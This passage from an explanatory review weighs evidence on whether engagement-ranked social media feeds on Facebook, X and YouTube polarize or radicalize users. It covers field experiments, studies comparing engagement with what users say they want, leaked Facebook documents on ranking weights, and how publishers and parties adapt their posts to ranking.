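The study's results conflict with those of Guess and colleagues less than suggested by an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, who described the study as a direct challenge to them. The chronological feed on Facebook cut uvincivil posts by 43% but raised political posts and those from untrustworthy sources, and these changes might cancel out. Piccardi's team made large changes, but only to the posts they expected to matter. They also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Hostile posts initially made up 10.6% of what participants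 saw, while uncivil posts made up 3.2% of Facebook feeds in 2020, though the two studies defined these categories differently.

The experiment supports premise 4 of Stuart Russell's argument, that exposure changes people, at least in their feelings toward the other party over a week. It gives less support to premise 2, that extreme content draws more engagement. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Piccardi and colleagues still think engagement ranking probably amplifies hostile posts, since about a third of the political posts it would promote are hostile. Their evidence suggests this would happen because the recommender favours political posts in general, not hostile ones in particular.

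The platform also seemed to lose little engagement by removing hostile posts. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly in either version, but the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a loss that a company would care about.

### No measure of extremism

These experiments measured how people felt about the other party, which issues they prioritized, and what they thought of Trump's prosecutors or of Zelensky, but none measured radicalization into extremism. Moving 5 points toward the Republican position on immigration or feeling 2 degrees colder toward Democrats is not radicalization in any ordinary sense. Removing reshared posts did not detectably change answers to a question about support for political violence, which was the closest any of the experiments came to measuring radicalization.

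As with the browsing panels, averages could hide rare cases. If Facebook's algorithm moved 1% of its users by two standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, inside the ±0.03 interval. One percent of the roughly 231 million adult accounts in the United States is 2.3 million people, though there is no evidence that such a group exists.

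The people most at risk are probably also missing from the samples, because all of these studies depended on volunteers. The experiment on reshared posts recruited 193,880 people, 1.3% of the users who saw the invitation. Followers of extremist channels may be as reluctant to join a study run with Facebook as highly resentful people were to join Chen and colleagues' panel.

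## Whether engagement measures what users want

Under the demand-driven account, what people watch is evidence of what they want. Chen and colleagues found that people who watched extremist channels mostly subscribed to them and had often scored high on resentment years earlier. On this account, that suggests YouTube was giving these people what they wanted. Economists call a want inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. They usually trust it more than a stated preference, because what people say they want may not predict what they do.

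A platform's broad aim is to keep people entertained, but that aim doesn't determine which post to show a particular user next. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) describes this gap, which platforms fill by predicting engagement. Engagement is therefore a measurable proxy for something the platform can't observe directly.

A man who opens a video that insults his party may like such videos, or he may have clicked out of annoyance and regretted it. The platform records the same click in both cases. Researchers have to ask him which it was, and two teams have compared Twitter users' answers with what the ranking showed them.

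### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, covering the page so that nobody saw the posts before rating them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated these roughly twenty posts in random order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated how partisan and hostile the post was, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

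The chronological list is a useful baseline because it comes from accounts the same user chose to follow. Earlier researchers had found that angry posts draw more engagement, but that could just mean that many people follow angry accounts. In this comparison, the ranking showed more angry posts than the user's choice of accounts would explain.

| Share of political posts | Chronological | Engagement-ranked |
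| --- | --- | --- |
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Across all posts, the engagement-ranked ones expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. After reading them, people felt worse about the opposing side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). These are immediate reactions to single posts, so they don't contradict the Facebook experiment in which three months of a different feed left affective polarization unchanged. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, rather than readers, label the posts.

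Overall, users preferred the engagement-ranked posts to the chronological ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, a weaker preference than would be expected if engagement measured what people want. They rated the political posts that the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations *lower* than those in the chronological list, so any gain must have come from posts about other things. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed.

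This is the most direct evidence against treating engagement as a measure of what people want, but it has weaknesses. The chronological list already reflects a kind of stated preference, because people chose whom to follow, so it is a harder baseline to beat than a random selection of posts. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm influences those choices too. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The table also suggests that people may have given the algorithm's posts low ratings because more of them came from the other political side.

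### A feed built from the answers

The team's second analysis supports that explanation. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring posts. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from showing fewer posts by the other side, and the drop in hostility from showing fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed.

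A liberal might see twenty posts, including three in which conservatives insult liberals and four in which liberals insult conservatives. If she says she wants to see the second group but not the first, a feed based on her answers will have four hostile posts instead of seven, all aimed at conservatives. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between feeds ranked by stated preferences and feeds ranked by engagement in how posts made people feel about either side.

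The researchers also found a partial remedy. Posts could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the first version of the feed broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to political opponents, the feed became much less hostile and no longer shifted toward the reader's own side. This suggests that people would often have been as content with a civil post as with a hostile one.

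The test was only a simulation using about twenty posts per person, and Twitter had already picked half of them for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, including polite ones from the other side, which hardly appeared in this pool.

### Values and replies on X

A post-by-post survey captures reactions to particular authors and topics. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied users' personal values, which are more stable. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their values on a scale from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory distinguishes 19 of them, such as caring, tradition, achievement and hedonism. A browser extension collected each participant's For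 You and Following feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values expressed in each post.

The researchers used only posts from accounts each person followed to calculate which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed. X promoted posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring for others, dependability, and concern for humanity and nature.

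They then compared each user's ranking of the 19 values with the order in which X promoted them, using a rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Among five of the values, X's order was security, tradition, nature, concern for humanity, and caring. A hypothetical user who ranks them caring, humanity, nature, security, tradition gets a correlation of −0.9. Another who ranks them security, tradition, caring, nature, humanity gets +0.7, even though X promoted the values in the same order for both.

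| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X promoted, in a second study | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

For both parties together, people's values had a correlation of −0.150 with those in the posts X promoted and +0.302 with those in posts from the accounts they followed. The parties did not differ on the correlation with followed accounts. So people followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X's selection from those accounts leaned the other way. The negative result is solid only for Democrats, because the small negative correlation for Republicans became a small positive one in the second study.

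Epstein and colleagues trace the conflict to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but replied to ones that fitted less well, sometimes to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions, but in the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If a Democrat replies angrily to a post about border security, X ranks more such posts highly for her, and she then has more to reply to. They call this a flywheel, and think it turns faster for Democrats because so much of what gets engagement on X expresses values that Republicans hold.

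The researchers have better evidence for the gap than for this explanation. Their study was observational, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. They recorded 961 interactions with labelled posts, from 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to these interactions, the explanation rests on about 65 replies, split between the parties. The extension recorded those replies in the 24 hours after it had collected the feeds, so they can't have shaped the feeds in the study. The researchers have to assume that the same people had been replying in the same way before.

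The partisan difference may have a simpler explanation. The researchers apparently estimated one set of promotion scores across all users, and if so, X's general tilt may simply have suited Republicans better, as in the example of the two users. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues found a conservative tilt in X's feed a year earlier. Epstein told 404 Media that he did not know why Democrats fared worse, but mentioned a larger supply of right-wing posts and a psychological difference in what people respond to as possible reasons.

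Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the study, goes beyond the paper in reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. The likes and reposts in the table show the opposite, and they far outnumbered the replies.

### The reply from X's former head of product

In a post on 18 August 2026, the day after the study appeared, Nikita Bier blamed the reply predictor for ragebait. The month before, X had boosted the predictor fifteenfold for posts from friends, which he said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

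The invented feed from the first section shows how such a boost could work. The friend's holiday photo scored 0.10 for its likely likes and 0.05 for its likely replies, and it ranked below an angry political post that scored 0.303. Multiplying the reply part by 15 raises the photo to 0.85, well above the angry post if a stranger wrote it. The angry post still ranks above the news article, though, and if a friend wrote it, the boost raises its score to about 5.9. The boost changes whose replies count most, but it treats angry and friendly replies the same.

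Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reported that Bier had announced what seems to be the same change in July, as a "small tweak" for accounts that follow each other. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted at the time that X had not explained how it would measure success. Bier gave no data or definition of ragebait in August either, so nobody outside the company can check the tenfold reduction. His admission about angry replies supports the proposed mechanism, but not the partisan difference. The study's data are from late 2024, so the correlations in the table may no longer describe X.

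X has also begun to correct the signal in other ways. Mick, a user who read the public code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X labels posts that fish for replies and may stop counting the replies it predicts for them, though he could not confirm that this was switched on. Elon Musk has announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. Reading time could have the same fault as replies, because a heated argument can hold someone's attention to the end as well as a good explanation can.

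### Enjoying it and wishing for something else

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people get what they say they want, which neither Twitter study did. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and how much they would "ideally" like to read each of a set of news articles, and trained a separate model to predict each answer. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants indicated their interest in 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the "actual" model, the "ideal" model or a random draw. Participants chose whether to take the recommendation, but all of them eventually read the article so that the researchers could compare everyone's reactions.

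The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have chosen different articles. Scores in every row but the first are on a seven-point scale.

| | "Actual" recommendation | "Ideal" recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
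| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The "actual" model tended to recommend items like a celebrity paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model items like personal finance tips. People clicked on the scandal more and also enjoyed it more, so their clicks reflected a real preference, though they also wished to be reading something else. Neither preference is obviously the true one. Someone who enjoys ten minutes of gossip hasn't been harmed just because she would have felt more virtuous reading about personal finance.

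The two models chose the same article for roughly two-fifths of the people who got a personalized recommendation, assuming the three groups were about the same size. A click-trained recommender would have served those people's ideals too, at least when choosing one article from a pool of ten.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The interviewees attributed this mismatch to algorithms that reward engagement over quality. That is their own theory, and the more comfortable one for them. The researchers deliberately interviewed only people with this mismatch, so the study can't show how common it is.

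People also engage for reasons other than enjoyment or anger. Teenagers interviewed for a 2026 study, *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health*, said platforms counted their attention as interest when they had engaged out of concern or to support someone. If a girl comments on a friend's post about self-harm to offer help, the recommender may show her more posts about self-harm.

This evidence makes it hard to defend either reading of the click as a general rule. On X, likes and reposts tracked people's values reasonably well, but replies didn't. Engagement signals differ in how much they reveal about what a person would endorse, and the recommender's weights determine which signals dominate. Subscribing is a deliberate request for more, so Chen and colleagues' subscription data support the demand-driven account better than view counts do.

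### Trouble with asking people

Stated preferences have their own biases, most familiarly that people like to look good. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by asking their interviewees to build a feed for an invented person. The interviewees chose more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. But people may choose accurate and diverse news more readily for an invented person than for themselves. Khambatta and colleagues' word "ideally" may likewise lead people to answer as the person they would like to be.

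Survey answers are also scarce. A platform sees every click, but it can ask about only a tiny share of posts before users get tired, and an answer about one post is little help in predicting the answer about the next. Some platforms already train models to predict survey answers and use the predictions in their ranking. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms who agreed that this can make users more likely to stay. X also predicts whether a user will mark a post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. These actions are closer to stated preferences than a reply is, and X lowers a post's score when it predicts them. But they mostly catch posts that users reject outright, and users won't press "not interested" on a quarrel while they are enjoying it.

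Asking users about their general values avoids asking about each post, but those values then have to be translated into a ranking. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Epstein's, re-ranked people's own X feeds by the Schwartz values they said they cared about. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people could tell the re-ranked feed from the original without labels, but this became harder when they adjusted many values at once. A user who asks for more caring, more novelty and less dominance may get a feed in which none of these changes is noticeable.

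Across 188 of these feeds, the new order had almost nothing in common with X's. The average Kendall's τ was 0.06, which means the two rankings put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a shuffled feed. The large difference between the rankings doesn't show that the re-ranked feed was better, and recognizing a feed as matching one's values is a weaker test than preferring to use it for a month.

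Ranking by values could also narrow what people see. In an interview with 404 Media, Epstein called the prospect of value echo chambers "a very scary and dark reality", but guessed that many people would ask for diverse posts if given the chance. When Milli and colleagues asked participants about actual posts, they mostly turned down posts from the other political side.

### Dissatisfied users and radicalized users

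The Twitter and X studies found that ranking posts by predicted engagement, a proxy for what users want, gave people more of the political content they engaged with and less of what they said they wanted. This can happen without anyone intending it, although by Bier's account X knew about the problem with angry replies before fixing it.

The gap between what users engage with and what they want is a different finding from radicalization, and neither implies the other. A Democrat might spend every evening arguing with strangers on X and wish she didn't. The recommender is failing her by her own standards, but her views may not have changed in five years. Participants in these studies didn't have to change their minds for the gap to appear, so it doesn't depend on Stuart Russell's premise that users shift toward extremes.

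The reverse case is a man who subscribes to David Duke's channel and would say in a survey that he wants to see more such videos. By the measure that Milli and colleagues used, a feed full of them would suit him perfectly, even if YouTube's recommendations had created his interest in them. Ranking by stated preference would help the woman who regrets her arguments, but it would keep showing him the videos.

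## Company records and the effect of ranking on content producers

Only YouTube could find out whether a recommendation led that man to subscribe. Platforms record what they show users and what those users do next, and they can test ranking changes on huge numbers of people before adopting them. Outsiders have seen little of this evidence except through leaks, most of them from Facebook. The largest came in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, left the company with copies of tens of thousands of internal documents. She disclosed them to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a consortium of news organizations read redacted versions, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

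### How people joined extremist groups

The most quoted figure comes from a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist and researcher at Facebook, about large German political groups on the platform. According to her presentation, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools, mostly two features called "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that she had also found extremist content thriving in more than a third of the German groups.

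Joining a Facebook group is a commitment much like subscribing to a YouTube channel, and the browsing panels could not show what led people to subscribe. Lee's figure suggests that people usually joined the groups it covers through Facebook's own suggestions.

Horwitz and Seetharaman do not report how Lee calculated the figure. If she counted people who pressed "join" on a suggestion, the figure includes some who would have joined without it. In that case, 64 of every 100 people who joined did so from a suggestion. If half of those 64 would otherwise have found the group through a friend or a search, the recommender caused 32 of the 100 joins.

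Whether Facebook's tools favoured extremist groups also depends on what share of joins to ordinary groups came from suggestions. If that share was 64% as well, the tools helped extremist groups grow but did not favour them.

Other employees told the Journal that the problem went beyond Germany and groups. Facebook declined to say what it had done about the presentation, and a spokeswoman said it was "not the same company today". Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul*, reports that Facebook later said it had fixed the recommendation problems. Outsiders could not check this. In August 2020, Facebook's own data scientists judged about 70% of the 100 most active US political groups unfit to recommend because of problems like hate and misinformation. Facebook stopped recommending political groups before that year's election and made the ban permanent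 in January 2021.

People could also find such groups without the recommender. After the pause, a group called "Stop the Steal", which organized protests against the election result, gained 361,000 members in under 24 hours, and Horwitz reports that Facebook's algorithms did nothing to promote it. That fits the demand-driven account, but Facebook had other tools that sped up joining, such as bulk invitations. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that one member of the community around QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers, sent more than 377,000 group invitations in under five months, or about 2,500 a day. Before the election, Facebook capped invitations at 100 a day per person, which still allowed 1,000 members to send 100,000 in a day, but it later lifted the cap because it slowed the growth of groups.

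### A test user called Carol

In 2019 Facebook's researchers ran a small sock-puppet audit of their own platform, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", using new accounts that followed a few verified conservative pages, such as those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Facebook recommended polarizing pages within a day, conspiracy content within two days, and QAnon content in less than a week. By the second week, misleading or false content made up most of the test account's feed, according to CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users*.

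Facebook replied that this was a study of "one hypothetical user", and that it had helped the company decide to ban QAnon. The first point is a fair objection to any audit with a handful of accounts. An account with no friends that follows only a few political pages gives the recommender very little other information to use. The press accounts also leave out whether the test user accepted every suggestion, which would greatly affect what its feed contained by the third week.

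But Facebook, unlike outside auditors, could have counted how many real followers of those pages received the same suggestions and how many accepted them. Its reply to CBS News included no such count. An employee who left in late 2020 wrote that the company had known for over a year that its recommendation systems "can very quickly lead users" toward conspiracy theories. A test account can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens to real users.

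### Points for interaction

Leaked documents about Facebook's ranking formula describe how changing an engagement score affected the whole platform. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found two motives in the documents. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being, and he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on the site. Staff were also worried because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and they never worked out why.

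Facebook measured success with points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted these values based on how the people involved knew each other. Before those multipliers, a photo with 200 likes would earn 200 points, and a post with 20 likes and 10 long, angry comments would earn 320.

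In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If even a quarter of those comments counted as significant, the ranking would have given them the same weight as 120,000 likes. Peretti had a business interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

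Facebook's data scientists reached similar conclusions, writing in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula weighted heavily. In another internal report, described in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, they found that links provoking more negative comments were likely to get more traffic. In a document quoted by CNN (2021), staff named "optimizing for engagement" among the reasons hate speech and misinformation flourished on Facebook's platforms.

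In 2017 Facebook made each emoji reaction worth five likes, and a staff member warned at the time that this could favour controversial posts, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The weight applied to all five new reactions, including "love" and "haha", as Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out in response to headlines suggesting that Facebook had chosen to reward anger. This makes the case a better example of blind optimization, because Facebook wanted more reactions of any kind and got angry ones as well. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the company later lowered the weight of the angry reaction and finally cut it to zero.

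By Facebook's own measures, the 2018 change mostly worked. In tests that August, people were spending less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In surveys that summer, though, many users said their feeds had got worse.

### Decisions about the weights

Employees proposed fixes for years, and executives weighed them against engagement, fairness to publishers and accusations of political bias. An early project called "Sparing Sharing", from Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team working on the quality of the News Feed, aimed to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Facebook's ranking counted interactions, so someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had 100 times the influence of someone who did so on 15. The hyperactive accounts were also far more partisan than average. Joel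 Kaplan, the head of policy, was concerned about publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followers. People briefed on the decision told Horwitz and Seetharaman that Zuckerberg approved the project but cut its weighting by 80%.

In another proposal, data scientists wanted Facebook to stop boosting posts based on their predicted "downstream MSI", the comments and shares a post was likely to collect as it passed along a chain of reshares. In their tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. These tests are probably the best causal evidence in the documents, but they measured what people saw rather than what they came to believe, and Facebook has not published them in a form that others could check.

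When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending the change to other topics in April 2020, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, by her account, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook does not seem to have wanted an angrier platform in 2018, but by 2020 it knew about the side effect, and Zuckerberg had indicated to staff that he would give up very little engagement to reduce it. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

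Facebook defended the 2018 change in a memo to its staff, citing much the same evidence on long-run and international trends in polarization as Cunningham. This evidence is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarization, but it does not address the data scientists' narrower claim that a particular set of weights spread more toxic posts than another would have.

All of these records have biases. Haugen could copy only some of the company's documents, and many of those reported in the news came from teams whose job was to find problems. Facebook had good reason to play down harm when it spoke to regulators. Munger adds that platforms profit when people believe their algorithms are powerful, because they sell advertising on that basis.

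### YouTube's changes in 2019

In early 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. People could still find these videos by searching or by subscribing to the channels. YouTube later claimed that the change had cut the videos' watch time from recommendations by at least half. Popular Science found little public evidence for this claim. According to Dartmouth's *(Mis)Information Overload*, the lack of independent verification prompted the browser-extension study by Chen and colleagues. Their data begin in July 2020, so they could measure viewing after the change but not how much it had fallen.

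YouTube's figure is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. YouTube decided which videos counted, and readers can't tell how much viewing a percentage covers without a starting amount. The figure also leaves out viewing that did not come from recommendations. Suppose a man watched ten hours of borderline videos a month, six through recommendations and four through subscriptions. If he later watched three through recommendations and seven through subscriptions, YouTube could truthfully report that his recommended viewing had halved, though his total had not changed.

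If viewing did fall and did not simply move elsewhere, the drop would support the algorithm-driven account of the years before 2019, because it would mean people stopped watching much of this material once YouTube stopped suggesting it.

### When researchers collected the null results

Almost all of the strong null results date from after these changes. The table lists the main studies that found little or no push toward extremes, or no effect on attitudes.

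| Study | Platform | Period of the data | What it recorded or changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, browsing panel | YouTube | 2016–2019 | Videos watched, but no recommendations |
| Ledwich and Zaitsev | YouTube | 2019 | Recommendations to visitors with no history |
| Chen and colleagues | YouTube | July–December 2020 | Videos watched and recommendations |
| Brown and colleagues | YouTube | Autumn 2020 | Recommendations to real accounts |
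| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | September–December 2020 | Feed order |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots | YouTube | 2023, with histories from 2021–2022 | Recommendations to bots |

The main reason is that the public argument began in 2018, and researchers then needed time to build browser extensions and recruit participants. They can buy old browsing logs, but they cannot recover recommendations that nobody saved, so the one study in the table that reaches back well before 2019 has no data on them. Munger and Phillips's argument about demand also draws on earlier viewing, but it uses public view counts, which don't include recommendations either.

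The Facebook experiments also came after the company had begun changing its ranking. By September 2020 it had already reduced the downstream boost for political posts. Before the election it also stopped recommending political groups, so for much of the experiment the platform lacked the kind of tool that Lee had blamed for most joins to extremist groups. Facebook added the emergency measures that Bagchi and colleagues described to these two changes.

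The null results from 2020 are consistent with the view that YouTube's recommender never radicalized anyone, but also with the view that it radicalized many viewers in 2018 and the company then fixed it. How far back the results apply depends largely on how much the 2019 changes achieved, and the only estimate of that comes from YouTube.

### How ranking changes what producers make

Ranking can also affect people by changing what publishers, political parties, YouTubers and anyone else with an audience choose to post. Suppose a party posts 100 messages a month, half of them attacks on its opponents. The attacks draw more comments, so the ranking shows them to more people. The party's social media manager sees in the page statistics that attacks reach three times as many people as policy posts, and makes 80 of the next month's 100 posts attacks.

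Rival parties notice and post angrier content too. A party that refuses reaches fewer voters, and a publisher that refuses may lose so much traffic that it closes. Because producers who don't change can lose ground to angrier ones, the content on offer can become angrier even if no producer learns what the ranking rewards.

A follower who reads the party's posts in chronological order now sees 80 attacks a month instead of 50, even though no algorithm recommended them to her. If the party also hardens its policies because hard positions spread better, the change affects voters who have never used the platform.

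An experiment that randomly assigns individual users to different feeds cannot detect this. Let $q_0$ be the share of attacks that producers would post in a world without engagement ranking, $q_1$ the share they post in a world with it, and $b$ the extra share that the ranked feed adds by moving attacks up. A user with the ranked feed sees $q_1 + b$, and a user whom the researchers move to a chronological feed sees $q_1$. The experiment measures the difference:

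$$(q_1 + b) - q_1 = b$$

The full effect of engagement ranking is the difference from the world without it:

$$(q_1 + b) - q_0 = b + (q_1 - q_0)$$

If $q_0$ is 50%, $q_1$ is 80% and $b$ is 5 points, the experiment finds 5 points and the full effect is 35. A bigger sample would only make the 5-point estimate more precise. Both groups read posts that producers wrote for an audience with ranked feeds, and the experiment is too small to change how the producers behave. The 23,000 Facebook users in the chronological-feed experiment were about one in 10,000 of the platform's US adult accounts. A page with 100,000 American followers would have had about ten of them, too few for its manager to notice the change.

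To measure the full effect, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole country or language community, or give different producers different rewards. By 2020 Facebook had begun limiting the downstream boost more broadly in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Researchers could compare how posts changed there with how they changed in similar countries without the new limits. This would be weaker evidence than a randomized test, because Facebook presumably picked those countries for their political tensions.

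The size of $q_1 - q_0$ is an empirical question, and it could be close to zero.

### Evidence that producers respond

Political parties gave the most direct testimony. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company about the 2018 change. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from evenly split between positive and negative to 80% negative, explicitly because of the algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and they said they tried to avoid them but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some parties felt that the change was pushing them into "more extreme policy positions", according to CBS News' *European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more extreme*.

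These statements do not establish a cause. The parties estimated their own behaviour, and blaming Facebook is easier than taking responsibility for an ugly campaign. But they were admitting something unflattering, and parties in several countries described the mechanism in the same terms.

Outside data from the period are consistent with this account but do not isolate the cause. About 14 months after the change, a report by the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on Facebook, but Nieman Lab cautioned that the same content might have risen even without the algorithm's influence. A study of local US party pages allows a better comparison because it covers both Facebook and Twitter. In the first half of 2019, shares of Republican posts doubled relative to shares of Democratic posts on Facebook, although the Democrats posted more, and nothing similar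 happened on Twitter. The researchers said they could not establish the cause without access to the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The result also does not show whether either party's posts became more extreme.

Causal evidence supports one link, that people post more outrage when others reward it. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks*, Brady and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people whose outrage had drawn likes and shares tended to express more of it later. That analysis was observational, but the researchers also controlled the feedback in two experiments with 240 participants in total, and positive feedback led to more outrage. On Twitter, users in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was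 already common, responded less to feedback, so rewards may matter most for people who are not yet very angry.

The rewards in these experiments were reactions from other people, not a place in a ranked feed. Ranking should strengthen these rewards, since a post that reaches more people will usually get more likes, but Brady and colleagues did not test this.

Chandio and Nithyanand tried to find out whether angrier videos or angrier viewing comes first on YouTube. They looked for the channels favoured by the 52 people whose attitudes had hardened over the year. A channel qualified if the members of this group who watched it did so more than 1.5 times as often as they watched a typical channel. Videos from the 34 qualifying channels contained 39.8% more angry language than those from 203 channels with below-average scores.

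That gap may have little to do with extremism. News channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, made up 70% of the 34 channels but 34% of the 203. The larger group included more entertainment, such as compilations of people falling over. The measure does not compare the 52 people with anyone else, so it would also count a channel that everybody watches often.

The researchers then used Granger tests, which check whether earlier values of one series help predict later values of another. Among the 52 people, angry language in newly produced videos helped predict angry language in what they watched about three days later, and the reverse was also true. For language about power and out-groups, production helped predict viewing, but not the reverse. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production mostly drives consumption, with a feedback loop for anger.

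The evidence for this is weak. Six of the 24 tests were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, but the researchers reported whichever time lag gave the lowest P-value in each test, which could raise that to as many as five. A news event could also produce the same pattern if producers react to it first and viewers catch up later. The 52 people in the study cannot influence what CNN broadcasts, so a link from their viewing to production makes sense only if they represent a much larger audience. Chandio and Nithyanand say that the tests do not establish causality. They also had no data on recommendations, so even if there were a feedback loop, the study could not show that ranking caused it.

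Producers responded to their audiences long before feeds were ranked, as television executives did with ratings. Munger thinks feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, but much of it could come through comments, subscriptions and donations, which would exist without a recommender. The argument that engagement ranking does harm by changing what producers make also requires that ranking make this feedback stronger or angrier. The Polish party's account directly supports that claim, since the party said it had changed its posts when Facebook changed its ranking weights.

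David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, proposes treating engagement ranking as a "selection environment" for messages. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026), he argues that this explains how mixed findings about short-term persuasion can coexist with serious risks to the wider supply of information. He is right that the two are compatible, but his commentary interprets existing studies, and null results from experiments on individual users are just as compatible with ranking having no effect on the supply.
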